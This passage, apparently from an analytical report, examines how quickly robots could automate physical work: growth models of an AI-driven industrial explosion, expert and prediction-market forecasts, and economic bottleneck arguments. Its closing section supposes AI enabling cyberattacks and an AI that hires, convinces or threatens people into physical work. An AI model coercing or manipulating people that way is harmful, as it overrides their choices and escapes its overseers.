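The other method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid could earn back its cost. Davidson and Hadshar get about five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a $100,000 robot that works five times as many hours as an employee, and gets six months. Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen their figure to between one and two years, partly because a growing number of robots eventually needs more factories and machines. Finally, they shorten it to about a year, assuming that AI replaces human engineers and managers who account for half of a robot's cost.

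They put less weight on this second estimate, with good reason. It assumes that an hour of robot work still earns a human wage even when robots are plentiful. It also measures only a financial return, and however high that return is, nobody can make precision gearboxes until someone has built the machines to cut them.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that would take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would double infinitely many times within six years, which is physically impossible. Growth must therefore slow, either because the improvements slow down or because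 energy and materials run short. Davidson and Hadshar base a rough speed limit on animals such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days.

### Binder's calculation

Binder replaces these rough ratios with official tables of what every US industry buys from every other industry. His method has four steps:

1. Use the tables to find what each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel and electricity in a car.
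2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computer chips, which become two more products that the economy has to make.
4. Find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow at the same rate when they reinvest everything they don't use up.

In symbols, the method solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the inputs that industries use up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, B the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and g the growth rate.

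A made-up economy shows how this works. It makes only machines (including robots and buildings) and electricity, and nothing wears out. Each year it produces 100 units of machines and 10 of electricity. The machine makers use all the electricity, and they use 40 of the machines as parts, which leaves 60 for expansion. The machine makers have 60 units of equipment and the power companies have 40, so the economy adds 60 units a year to a stock of 100, a growth rate of 0.6 a year. If new machines start work at once, the economy doubles in ln 2/0.6 ≈ 1.2 years.

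Construction delays slow this growth. If every machine takes a year to install, today's new capacity comes from the smaller output of a year ago, and the growth rate satisfies g = 0.6e^(−g). This makes g about 0.4 per year, so capacity doubles about every 1.7 years.

Electricity takes longer to double at first because households use most of it. Suppose they use another 90 units a year, so that the economy starts with 100 units. Without construction delays, electricity output after t years is 90 + 10e^(0.6t). Output doubles to 200 units in 4.0 years and doubles again to 400 in another 1.7 years.

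The results from the real tables are close to these. Using tables that cover 398 industries and assuming robots cost $30,000, Part 1 finds that a fully automated economy would double in 1.2 years if it used its equipment as intensively as today's economy does, and in just under 11 months if factories ran around the clock. Costlier mining, costlier fuel and construction delays raise these doubling times to about 1.5 and 1.2 years respectively. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in 2.1 years at today's intensity, before any delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

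These rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 17% of output in that mix but only about 1% of US output today. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 to double again. Running factories around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but a half-year construction delay and a 50% savings rate bring it back to 4.3. The number of robots in the model passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

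Binder considers these figures conservative because they assume that robots would use methods designed for expensive human workers. In Part 3, he models an economy that drops offices and other things only people need, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and returns to older production methods. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needs many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton, which is an advantage once labor is nearly free. With these changes, his central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. He is less sure of these changes, several of which involve extrapolating far beyond the data.

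### Objections to the growth estimates

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That is a little over four doublings, which would leave some years to automate the remaining tasks. But this works only if the freed workers can learn those tasks quickly. A shortage of a few thousand experienced toolmakers could delay the early doublings even while millions of people had no work.

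Permits could also take longer than the building work. The fastest delay scenario in Part 3 sets regulatory time to zero, which is hard to believe for power lines and mines. In Part 2, a one-year delay on all new capital lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to 5.6, even with factories running around the clock. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth, but argues that if one country held back, the growth would move elsewhere. That is a reasonable argument that an industrial explosion would happen somewhere, but it does little to show how soon it would reach a country with slow permits.

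Binder himself takes energy limits seriously. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. The economy would double in about a year and a half on nuclear power or on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels, before counting construction delays. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

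The most important technical objection concerns scarce machines. Another commenter thought advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck, because chip making is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so building more plants could make up for long lead times. He added that he had not looked into it in detail, and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger sector. The transition model does have this weakness, because it has only 71 sectors and treats all machinery as one product. A robot maker that is short of gear-cutting machines can't use combine harvesters instead. Binder does say machine tools are in short supply, but his model can't show how long a shortage of one particular tool would last.

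Readers also asked who would buy so much output. One answer was that governments might want it for an arms race, but growth doesn't depend on that. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested only half its output, both the economy and the supply of consumer goods would still double every 20 months.

### Whether AI that can do remote work can also control robots

Binder's timeline starts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Teleoperating a robot is itself a remote job, so such an AI could do that too. But this would guarantee only that AI could match a human teleoperator, and teleoperation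 has so far been much slower than working by hand.

Experiments with language models give Binder some support. When GPT-6 Astra chose each movement itself, it scored 88% on Wang and colleagues' five physical tasks, about twice the score of the programs it had written in advance. Choosing each movement took a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt, compared with 3.8 minutes for a program written in advance. The models that did best on general tests of intelligence also tended to do best at controlling simulated robots. Fable 5.1 took two and a half hours to teach a 22-joint robot hand to type digits at five keys a second.

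Handling objects is still the weak point. Among failed attempts at the hardest simulated tasks where the program recorded the gripper's width, the gripper had closed on empty air 78% of the time. Typing on a number pad also requires much less control of force than bathing a patient does.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a case in which physical work takes ten million times as much computation as cognitive work. If computing power grew by about 22% a year, machines would automate cognitive work after 12 years and physical work after 92. These inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If computing power doubled every year, automating physical work would take 27 years.

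Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. It also gives very little indication of when one would happen. If AGI can control robots well from the start, Binder's model implies that there would be tens of millions of robots about four years later. If robots still struggle to handle cups and cables when AI can do every office job, those four years begin only once someone solves that problem, and until then AI would have to rely mostly on people for physical work.

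## What experts, forecasters and companies predict

Published predictions of when robots will be able to do physical work as well as people range from the end of 2026 to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about robots, and the rest comes from how each question was worded and who answered it.

### Surveys of experts

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The typical respondent gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker within ten years, wiring a new house within about 17, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27. Williams reported that AI reached the mathematical milestone in three years, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Robots still can't wire a house,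 so the respondents put the two tasks in the wrong order, although Moravec had observed 35 years earlier that physical skills can be harder to automate than reasoning.

The survey is better known for a strange gap between two other answers. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the survey's definition of full automation of labor, and gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

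The 69-year gap shows how much wording can change an answer. It doesn't estimate how long employers would need to adopt the machines, because both questions concerned what machines could do, not whether anyone used them. The gap more likely arose because the people who answered about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Somebody picturing a surgeon at work will think of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Some respondents may also have ignored the instructions and imagined real workplaces.

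The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). They estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

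Reports of this result often leave out the assumption that the event will happen this century. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance, so the chance of it happening by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Whether the event has happened is also partly a matter of opinion, since the test is whether more than half of the panel agree that it has.

Even if cognitive automation arrives around 2050 and physical automation comes later, robots may not be a long way off, because the 2050 date is for AI to beat excellent professionals in every occupation. AI might take over most office work long before then, and robots might do most warehouse work before AI surpasses the best people in some obscure specialty.

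The institute's first survey of this panel, in summer 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slowest, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional human help. On average, the experts expected 28% of the panel to choose this scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, and 23% to choose the fastest.

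Critics objected that the survey offered nothing slower than the slow scenario, so a panelist who doubted that robots would be loading dishwashers by 2030 still had to choose it. One of the researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A more basic problem for robots is that each scenario combined loading dishwashers with writing novels, software and scientific research, so nobody can tell how much of an answer was about robots.

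### A projection from past prices

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) extrapolates from past trends instead of collecting opinions. It finds that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but cost less than people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will reach 10% in 40 years, around 2066.

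The study also estimates how fast robots' abilities have grown. Of the physical work still beyond them at the start of a year, about 2% has typically come within their reach by the end of it. At that rate, the share of physical tasks robots cannot do would take 34 years to fall from a quarter to an eighth (0.98^34 ≈ 0.50).

Both projections would be far too slow if robot foundation models have broken the old trends, as some evidence suggests. The price trend largely reflects robots that had to be programmed for each job. The 40-year figure is still a useful warning because it estimates when robots will reach cost parity, while most of the earlier dates people quote are for when robots will be able to do the work.

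### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus combines its users' estimates of probabilities and dates. In 2026 it began a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI, including one on when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house. The table also includes dates from older Metaculus questions: *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*; *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), about changing diapers; and one about Tesla's robots that appears beside a Metaculus (2024) question.

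| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumers can get Tesla's robots | May 2029 | 161 | October 2025 |
| Robots on the market can build a personal computer by themselves | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| Somebody develops a reliable and general household robot | August 2032 | 53 | November 2025 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house by themselves | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
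| A robot on sale to the public can change a diaper safely and reliably without help | July 2041 | 18 | November 2025 |

These dates look inconsistent, because building a house involves wiring, plumbing and a muddy site, yet the forecast puts it only two years after assembling a computer and nine years before changing a diaper. The way the milestones are defined explains part of this. A robot could meet the house milestone by slowly building one small house on a prepared site, long before any builder would use it for regular work. The diaper milestone requires a product that parents can buy and trust with a baby, so its date includes years of safety testing.

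The small number of forecasters probably explains some of the rest. With only 16 forecasters, two or three newcomers with strong views can move the combined date by a year or more. The forecasts are also very uncertain. For the household robot, Metaculus shows a range of April 2029 to June 2038. This range is normally the middle half of the forecast, which would leave a one-in-four chance that the robot arrives after mid-2038.

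Forecasters also have little to gain from getting distant dates right. The diaper question is scheduled to close at the end of 2099, so many of the people answering it will never learn their score.

### Sales and prices

In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids for all purposes in 2025. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year from about 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030, the five-year total would be about 1.5 million, and most current buyers aren't households. The Metaculus forecast can therefore be right only if sales grow much faster than IDC expects or "domestic tasks" is defined loosely.

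The forecast that has changed most concerns whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. In October 2025, about 70 forecasters gave this a 45% chance. By July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* put the chance at 74%.

Real progress is one likely reason for the rise. The reasons listed with the forecast include Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, which appeared in April. But the price condition was already easy to meet, since Unitree sells humanoids for $4,900. The wording also doesn't require the robot to be reliable or fast, so a toy that learned to wave by watching a clip might qualify. Uncertainty about the resolution criteria is itself one of the listed reasons for a higher probability. The group of forecasters also changed between October and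 July, so part of the rise may come from the newcomers.

Other forecasts in the Epoch AI series, on money and manufacturing, suggest that robotics won't be short of investment. In early December 2026, 31 forecasters gave an 80% chance that some state or organization would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. A project of that size could create the kind of surge in demand that Denain and Rivière studied, although launching a project is much easier than spending the money. Fifteen forecasters expected four or five robotics companies to reach valuations above $100 billion before 2032, and 11 expected Chinese firms to ship about two-thirds of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030.

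### The household robot on Manifold

Users of Manifold bet play money on questions that other users write. One market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030, has unusually detailed criteria:

- The robot must work in a variety of homes, including ones with more than one floor, and handle fragile objects safely.
- It must do at least five of six complete chores: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, plant care and basic pet care.
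- It may need human help in no more than 5% of attempts.
- It may take up to five times as long as a person.
- Independent reviews or good case studies must document its performance in real homes.

This milestone is demanding, even though the robot doesn't have to be on sale. Laundry alone includes sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting the clothes away. In Figure's 2026 trial in 30 unfamiliar homes, robots failed to finish 44% of attempts at simpler chores. To reach the milestone, they would need to cut that failure rate to about a ninth within three years, and on longer chores. Generalist's models improved even more than that between November 2025 and April 2026, but only on a few simple tasks in places the company had chosen. The time limit is easier to meet, since many robots already take no more than five times as long as a person.

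Manifold's traders gave the robot a 67% chance in January 2025. Their estimate was 52% in July, 53% in Manifold's November figures and 49% in its December figures. An estimate with a fixed deadline can fall simply because time passes. If the robot were equally likely to arrive in each year, a 67% chance over five years would mean about 20% a year, or 59% over four years. The December estimate was lower than 59%, so on that assumption traders became more pessimistic during 2025. That estimate came before robot test scores jumped in autumn 2026, so it is a poor guide to what traders would say now.

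Metaculus users were more doubtful about a very similar robot. In November 2025 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by April 2029 and a 50% chance by August 2032, which implies about 30% by the start of 2030, compared with Manifold's price of 53% that month. Different criteria could explain some of this gap. So could the Manifold market's rules, because the trader who wrote the question will decide the outcome at their own discretion, and other traders have to guess how strict that person will be.

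### Named optimists and skeptics

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, is among the most optimistic leading researchers. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median date for robots that can run a household by themselves was 2030. Holson, after revising his forecast, thinks home robots are at least six years away. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, has predicted that a humanoid for household chores will arrive around 2035.

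Company executives give the earliest dates. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that covers an MIT Technology Review article, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability that year, and Elon Musk thinks Tesla could sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. The head of the German company Neura Robotics goes further in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, predicting that robots will take over all physical work within two to five years.

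Nvidia sells the chips that robots use, and the other two companies sell robots, so each executive gains if investors and customers believe an early date. That doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but it makes skepticism from the same industry more informative. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids, says it is fundamentally flawed to think that more training data is the answer. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compares today's humanoids to Apple's failed Newton handheld computer. He thinks they are the right idea but the technology isn't ready.

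Experts disagreed about the state of robotics at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. The World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) reports that other speakers thought the core technical work was largely complete, though home robots needed further advances. Neither claim includes a date, so they can't be scored as forecasts.

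Brooks is the most prominent skeptic to have published dated predictions. He forecasts that robots' hands will still be "pathetic" beyond 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he also predicted that walking humanoids would stay too unsafe to be near people unless engineers invented new mechanical systems. He has since explained that deployed robot hands may improve markedly and still be pathetic by comparison. A robot with poor hands could pack most boxes and load most dishwashers, so he could be right about hands even if robots took over much of the physical work in warehouses. His prediction about hands will also be hard to judge in 2036 because "pathetic" has no measurable threshold.

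Some forecasts are about a later milestone, AI that needs no human labor at all. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy Lee and Ajeya Cotra debate when that might happen.

### How Brooks's 2018 predictions have turned out

Brooks has graded his 2018 predictions every January since. In 2026 he concluded that they had held up well, though they were slightly too optimistic overall.

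| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle to just inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use 2028 | No demonstration yet; he expects none in use this decade |
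| Researchers agree on the next big thing in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |

His record is less impressive than it looks, because most of his robotics predictions give only an earliest date and can be wrong only if the robot arrives before then. Somebody who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have an equally good record on robots so far, without telling us when to expect them. A prediction with both an earliest and a latest date is a better test. He got one of these right, on when the next big thing in AI would arrive, though he had not guessed that it would be language models. His other important range, 2030 to 2040 for dexterous hands, is still open.

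Brooks's method also has a known weakness, which is that it can underestimate how fast hardware spreads. He did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches would grow 38% a year for eight years. Complicated hardware can evidently spread quickly when one company has strong reasons to keep using it, and his case against humanoids depends partly on hardware spreading slowly.

His argument is stronger when he compares companies' claims with past rates of adoption. He cites a chief executive who predicted that 10% of US households would have a humanoid by 2030. The US has about 130 million households, so that means 13 million robots, more than eight times as many as IDC's forecast implies the whole world will buy by then.

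Brooks also tries to identify achievements that look complete but depend on hidden human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. At some, they sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A forecast that robots will do a job "autonomously" by a given year may be impossible to grade unless companies reveal how often people step in.

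### Musk's dates for Optimus

In April 2022 Musk hoped that Tesla would start producing Optimus in 2023. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would have useful robots in low production for its own factories in 2025 and, "hopefully", in high production for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he expected Tesla to make several thousand that year, but it shipped a few hundred at most. He now expects the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027.

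In the 27 months between July 2024 and October 2026, Tesla's date for supplying humanoids to other companies moved back by one to two years. If it keeps slipping by about eight months a year, the first deliveries will come around 2030. Two dates are weak evidence for a trend, but forecasters on Metaculus also doubted Musk's plans. In October 2025, they gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027.

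Huang's prediction has less than a month left to come true. The best general models finish about half of their household chores, so the prediction will be wrong by any ordinary meaning of human ability.

### Do forecasters underestimate robots?

Forecasts about AI in general, by contrast, have recently tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He found that what those leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

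Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% success. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

If experts underestimate the pace of progress in cognitive work, the panel's date of 2050 is probably too late. It is much less clear that dates for robots need the same correction, because a software model, unlike a robot, can be on sale the day after it passes a test. Taken literally, Todd's rule would turn Neura's two to five years into two to 15, a range too wide to be of much use. The rule also comes from companies whose main product already worked.

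Forecasters have tended to underestimate what robots could demonstrate and how many humanoids companies would ship. Holson expected his household challenges to last for years, and market researchers had to raise their shipment forecasts within months. But nobody has yet shown the delivery robot that Brooks thought might appear in a laboratory by 2025. Dependable products have usually come later than companies and researchers predicted, as with Optimus and the household robots that Moravec expected by 2010. Predicted dates for test scores are therefore probably too late, and those for dependable products too early, especially if the forecaster is selling the product.

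## Whether AI can be transformative before it automates physical work

Only some definitions of advanced AI require robots, so forecasters who agree about the technology can still give very different dates. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made this easier to measure. Growth in the world economy rose about tenfold during the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year, so she defined transformative AI as software that could raise today's growth rate tenfold, to about 30% a year. Neither definition mentions robots, which leaves open whether AI could have such an effect without them.

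### What the definitions require

Definitions of AGI usually describe abilities rather than effects. Cotra quotes two in a January 2026 essay. Wikipedia's covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical work. OpenAI's covers "most economically valuable work", and an AI could probably meet it without doing physical work, since about 65% of US work hours are nonphysical. Some people go further and consider AI with a body a prerequisite for AGI, as Sexton notes in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*

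The best-known forecasting question about AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), includes a physical test. To count as general AI, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test with skeptical judges, do well on exams and programming problems, and, given suitable robot arms, assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The assembly test is far less demanding than physical jobs because it ignores speed and cost. The median forecast moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to September 2032 by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. AI improved a great deal in that time, so doubts about the model car may explain some of the shift, though about 300 new forecasters also joined.

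Full automation of labor, in the sense of the AI Impacts survey, covers every occupation, including plumbing and nursing.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do every remote job in 2032 and a robot to build the model car in 2034. She expects robots to do every physical job more cheaply than people in 2045, and the world economy to grow by 30% a year from 2048. She thinks machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories with no human help in 2055. These made-up dates show how far apart the answers can be for one person with one set of beliefs.

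| Definition | Physical ability required | Her date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do all remote work | None | 2032 |
| General AI on Metaculus | Assembling a model car | 2034 |
| Full automation of labor | Every paid physical job | 2045 |
| Transformative AI, measured by growth | None by definition, perhaps a great deal in practice | 2048 |
| Self-sufficient AI | All the work of maintaining and expanding the machines | 2055 |

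She could also call AI transformative in the 2030s if she thought its scientific discoveries mattered as much as the industrial revolution. Her date is 2048 because she believes the growth can't come before robots do, and economists disagree about that.

### The bottleneck argument

Physical work could be a "weak link" for AI, an essential part that limits the whole however good the other parts are. An AI that drew perfect plans for a million houses would add few homes if the number of builders stayed the same. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes how the Stanford economist Charles Jones illustrates weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 when a rubber seal failed.

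A production function shows how much this matters. Suppose output Y depends equally on cognitive work C and physical work P, and each starts at 1:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, cognitive and physical work are complements, so extra cognitive work is of limited use without more physical work.

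If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/C + 1/P). As C grows without limit, 1/C approaches zero and output approaches twice its starting level. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(C × P), and a hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output tenfold. The table shows the effect on output when physical work stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the cognitive work | 100 times | Unlimited |
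|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Doubling output over ten years would require growth of about 7% a year, which is more than twice the world's recent rate but slower than China's during its long boom and far below 30%. With an elasticity of 1, growth of 30% a year would require cognitive work to grow by 69% a year (1.3² = 1.69). AI might well manage that. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) says that the price of having AI do a given task recently halved about every six months. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy four times as much work each year as the year before.

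### Which elasticity is right

Nobody has measured the elasticity between cognitive and physical work directly, so economists infer it from other evidence. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the elasticity between tasks is 0.3, mainly because studies of how easily machines replace labor give low values. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Similarly, farming's share of US output shrank to 1% or 2% as food became cheap to produce.

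The computer figures are good evidence about computers as tools but weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs, because older computers still needed people to decide what to do with them.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes in about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) calls much of Jones's thinking sensible but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner. Part of the dispute is therefore about when robots will arrive, and economic models offer little help in predicting that.

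Matthew Barnett argues for a high elasticity in Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*. He used a language model to classify US job tasks and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. He then considered what would happen if AI multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000. Output roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, which he considers too pessimistic, and grows more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. The doubling assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs; without that assumption, the formula gives a rise of only about 50%.

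Barnett's main evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers began working from home, yet output fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. He infers that remote work can replace in-person work quite easily. But an accountant working from home still does the same accounting, so the shift is weak evidence about whether more accounting could make up for a lack of bricklayers. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to remote work, and that government spending supported output during the pandemic.

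Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor, most of them between 1 and 3. This evidence is better but still indirect, because some skilled work, such as surgery, is physical.

Even if the elasticity is high today, it might not stay high. The comment on Barnett describes an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs some remote and some on-site work. Customers readily switch to whichever firm is cheaper, so the elasticity for the whole economy starts at about 10. As remote work becomes almost free, nearly all of both firms' spending goes to on-site work, the elasticity falls sharply, and output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. Other settings of the same model allow a 50-fold rise, so it shows only that a bottleneck could appear. Most growth models can't represent a changing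 elasticity. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses a single constant elasticity, and its documentation notes that the real pattern is probably much more complex.

An elasticity below 1 seems more likely for very large increases in cognitive work, because food, buildings and medical care all need some physical work that cognitive work can't replace. That would rule out unlimited growth from cognitive automation alone, but the limit could still be several times today's output.

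### Ways to raise the limit

The limit depends on how much of the economy counts as physical. With an elasticity of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, maximum output as a multiple of current output is one divided by the physical share. If everything outside Barnett's 34% counts as physical, the limit is about 1.5. An older study he cites found that jobs people can do from home earn 46% of US wages, which gives a limit of about 1.9. If only the main manual occupations limit production, the limit is above four, because they earn 24% of wages. Kording and Marinescu use a broad definition, under which teaching in a classroom and arguing a case in court are physical because somebody has to be there. Growth could therefore depend as much on whether customers would accept an AI teacher on a screen as on the quality of robot hands.

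People can also move to physical jobs, as Kording and Marinescu expect them to. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a formula that allows for this. Suppose AI does practically unlimited amounts of every task except a fraction f, and all other workers and resources move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is negative.

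If half of all tasks remain and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises fourfold. It doubles because cognitive work is unlimited, and doubles again because twice as many people do physical work. The table applies the formula to two estimates of what AI could not do without robots.

| Work that remains | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (physical work hours) | 8.2 times | 4.5 times |
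| 66% (tasks people cannot do remotely) | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

Even an 8.2-fold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 23% a year, short of the 30% threshold. A rise that large would require every displaced office worker to become as productive at physical work as the people already doing it, with enough tools and machines for all of them. The lower figures seem more realistic for the first decade.

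Research could raise the limit further. If better tools made each physical worker twice as productive, the maximum output in the simple model would also double. AI could design such tools without general-purpose robots, just as engineers designed the combine harvester. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their later productivity growth would not have happened. This suggests that specialized machines can raise productivity a lot, but those gains took seven decades, and people still have to build and install each machine.

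Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more compelling reasons why AI might not cause growth of 30% a year, but judge it unlikely to prevent such growth. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible delay between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. They point out that in models with bottlenecks, the last tasks to be automated add the most to output. This is a good reason to expect very fast growth once robots can do nearly everything. It also means that if physical tasks are automated last, most of the growth will happen only then.

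### Power and danger without robots

AI could change the world in ways that barely show up in growth figures. Mathematics, for example, requires no physical work, and Williams reported that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Biology and chemistry need experiments, but human technicians can carry them out on an AI's instructions. AI should advance these sciences more slowly than mathematics, because technicians work at human speed and cells take days to grow.

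Cyberattacks don't need robots either. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. In the simple model with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited cognitive work doubles output, while an attack that knocked out 90% of cognitive work, for example by disabling banks and office computers, would cut output by 82%. An attacker can do this by automating only the attack, while a manufacturer has to automate every step that holds up production to get the full benefit of AI.

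An AI that can hire, convince or threaten people can get them to do physical work. It is uncertain how persuasive AI will become, but a lack of robots would do little to limit this, because persuasion works through words and images.

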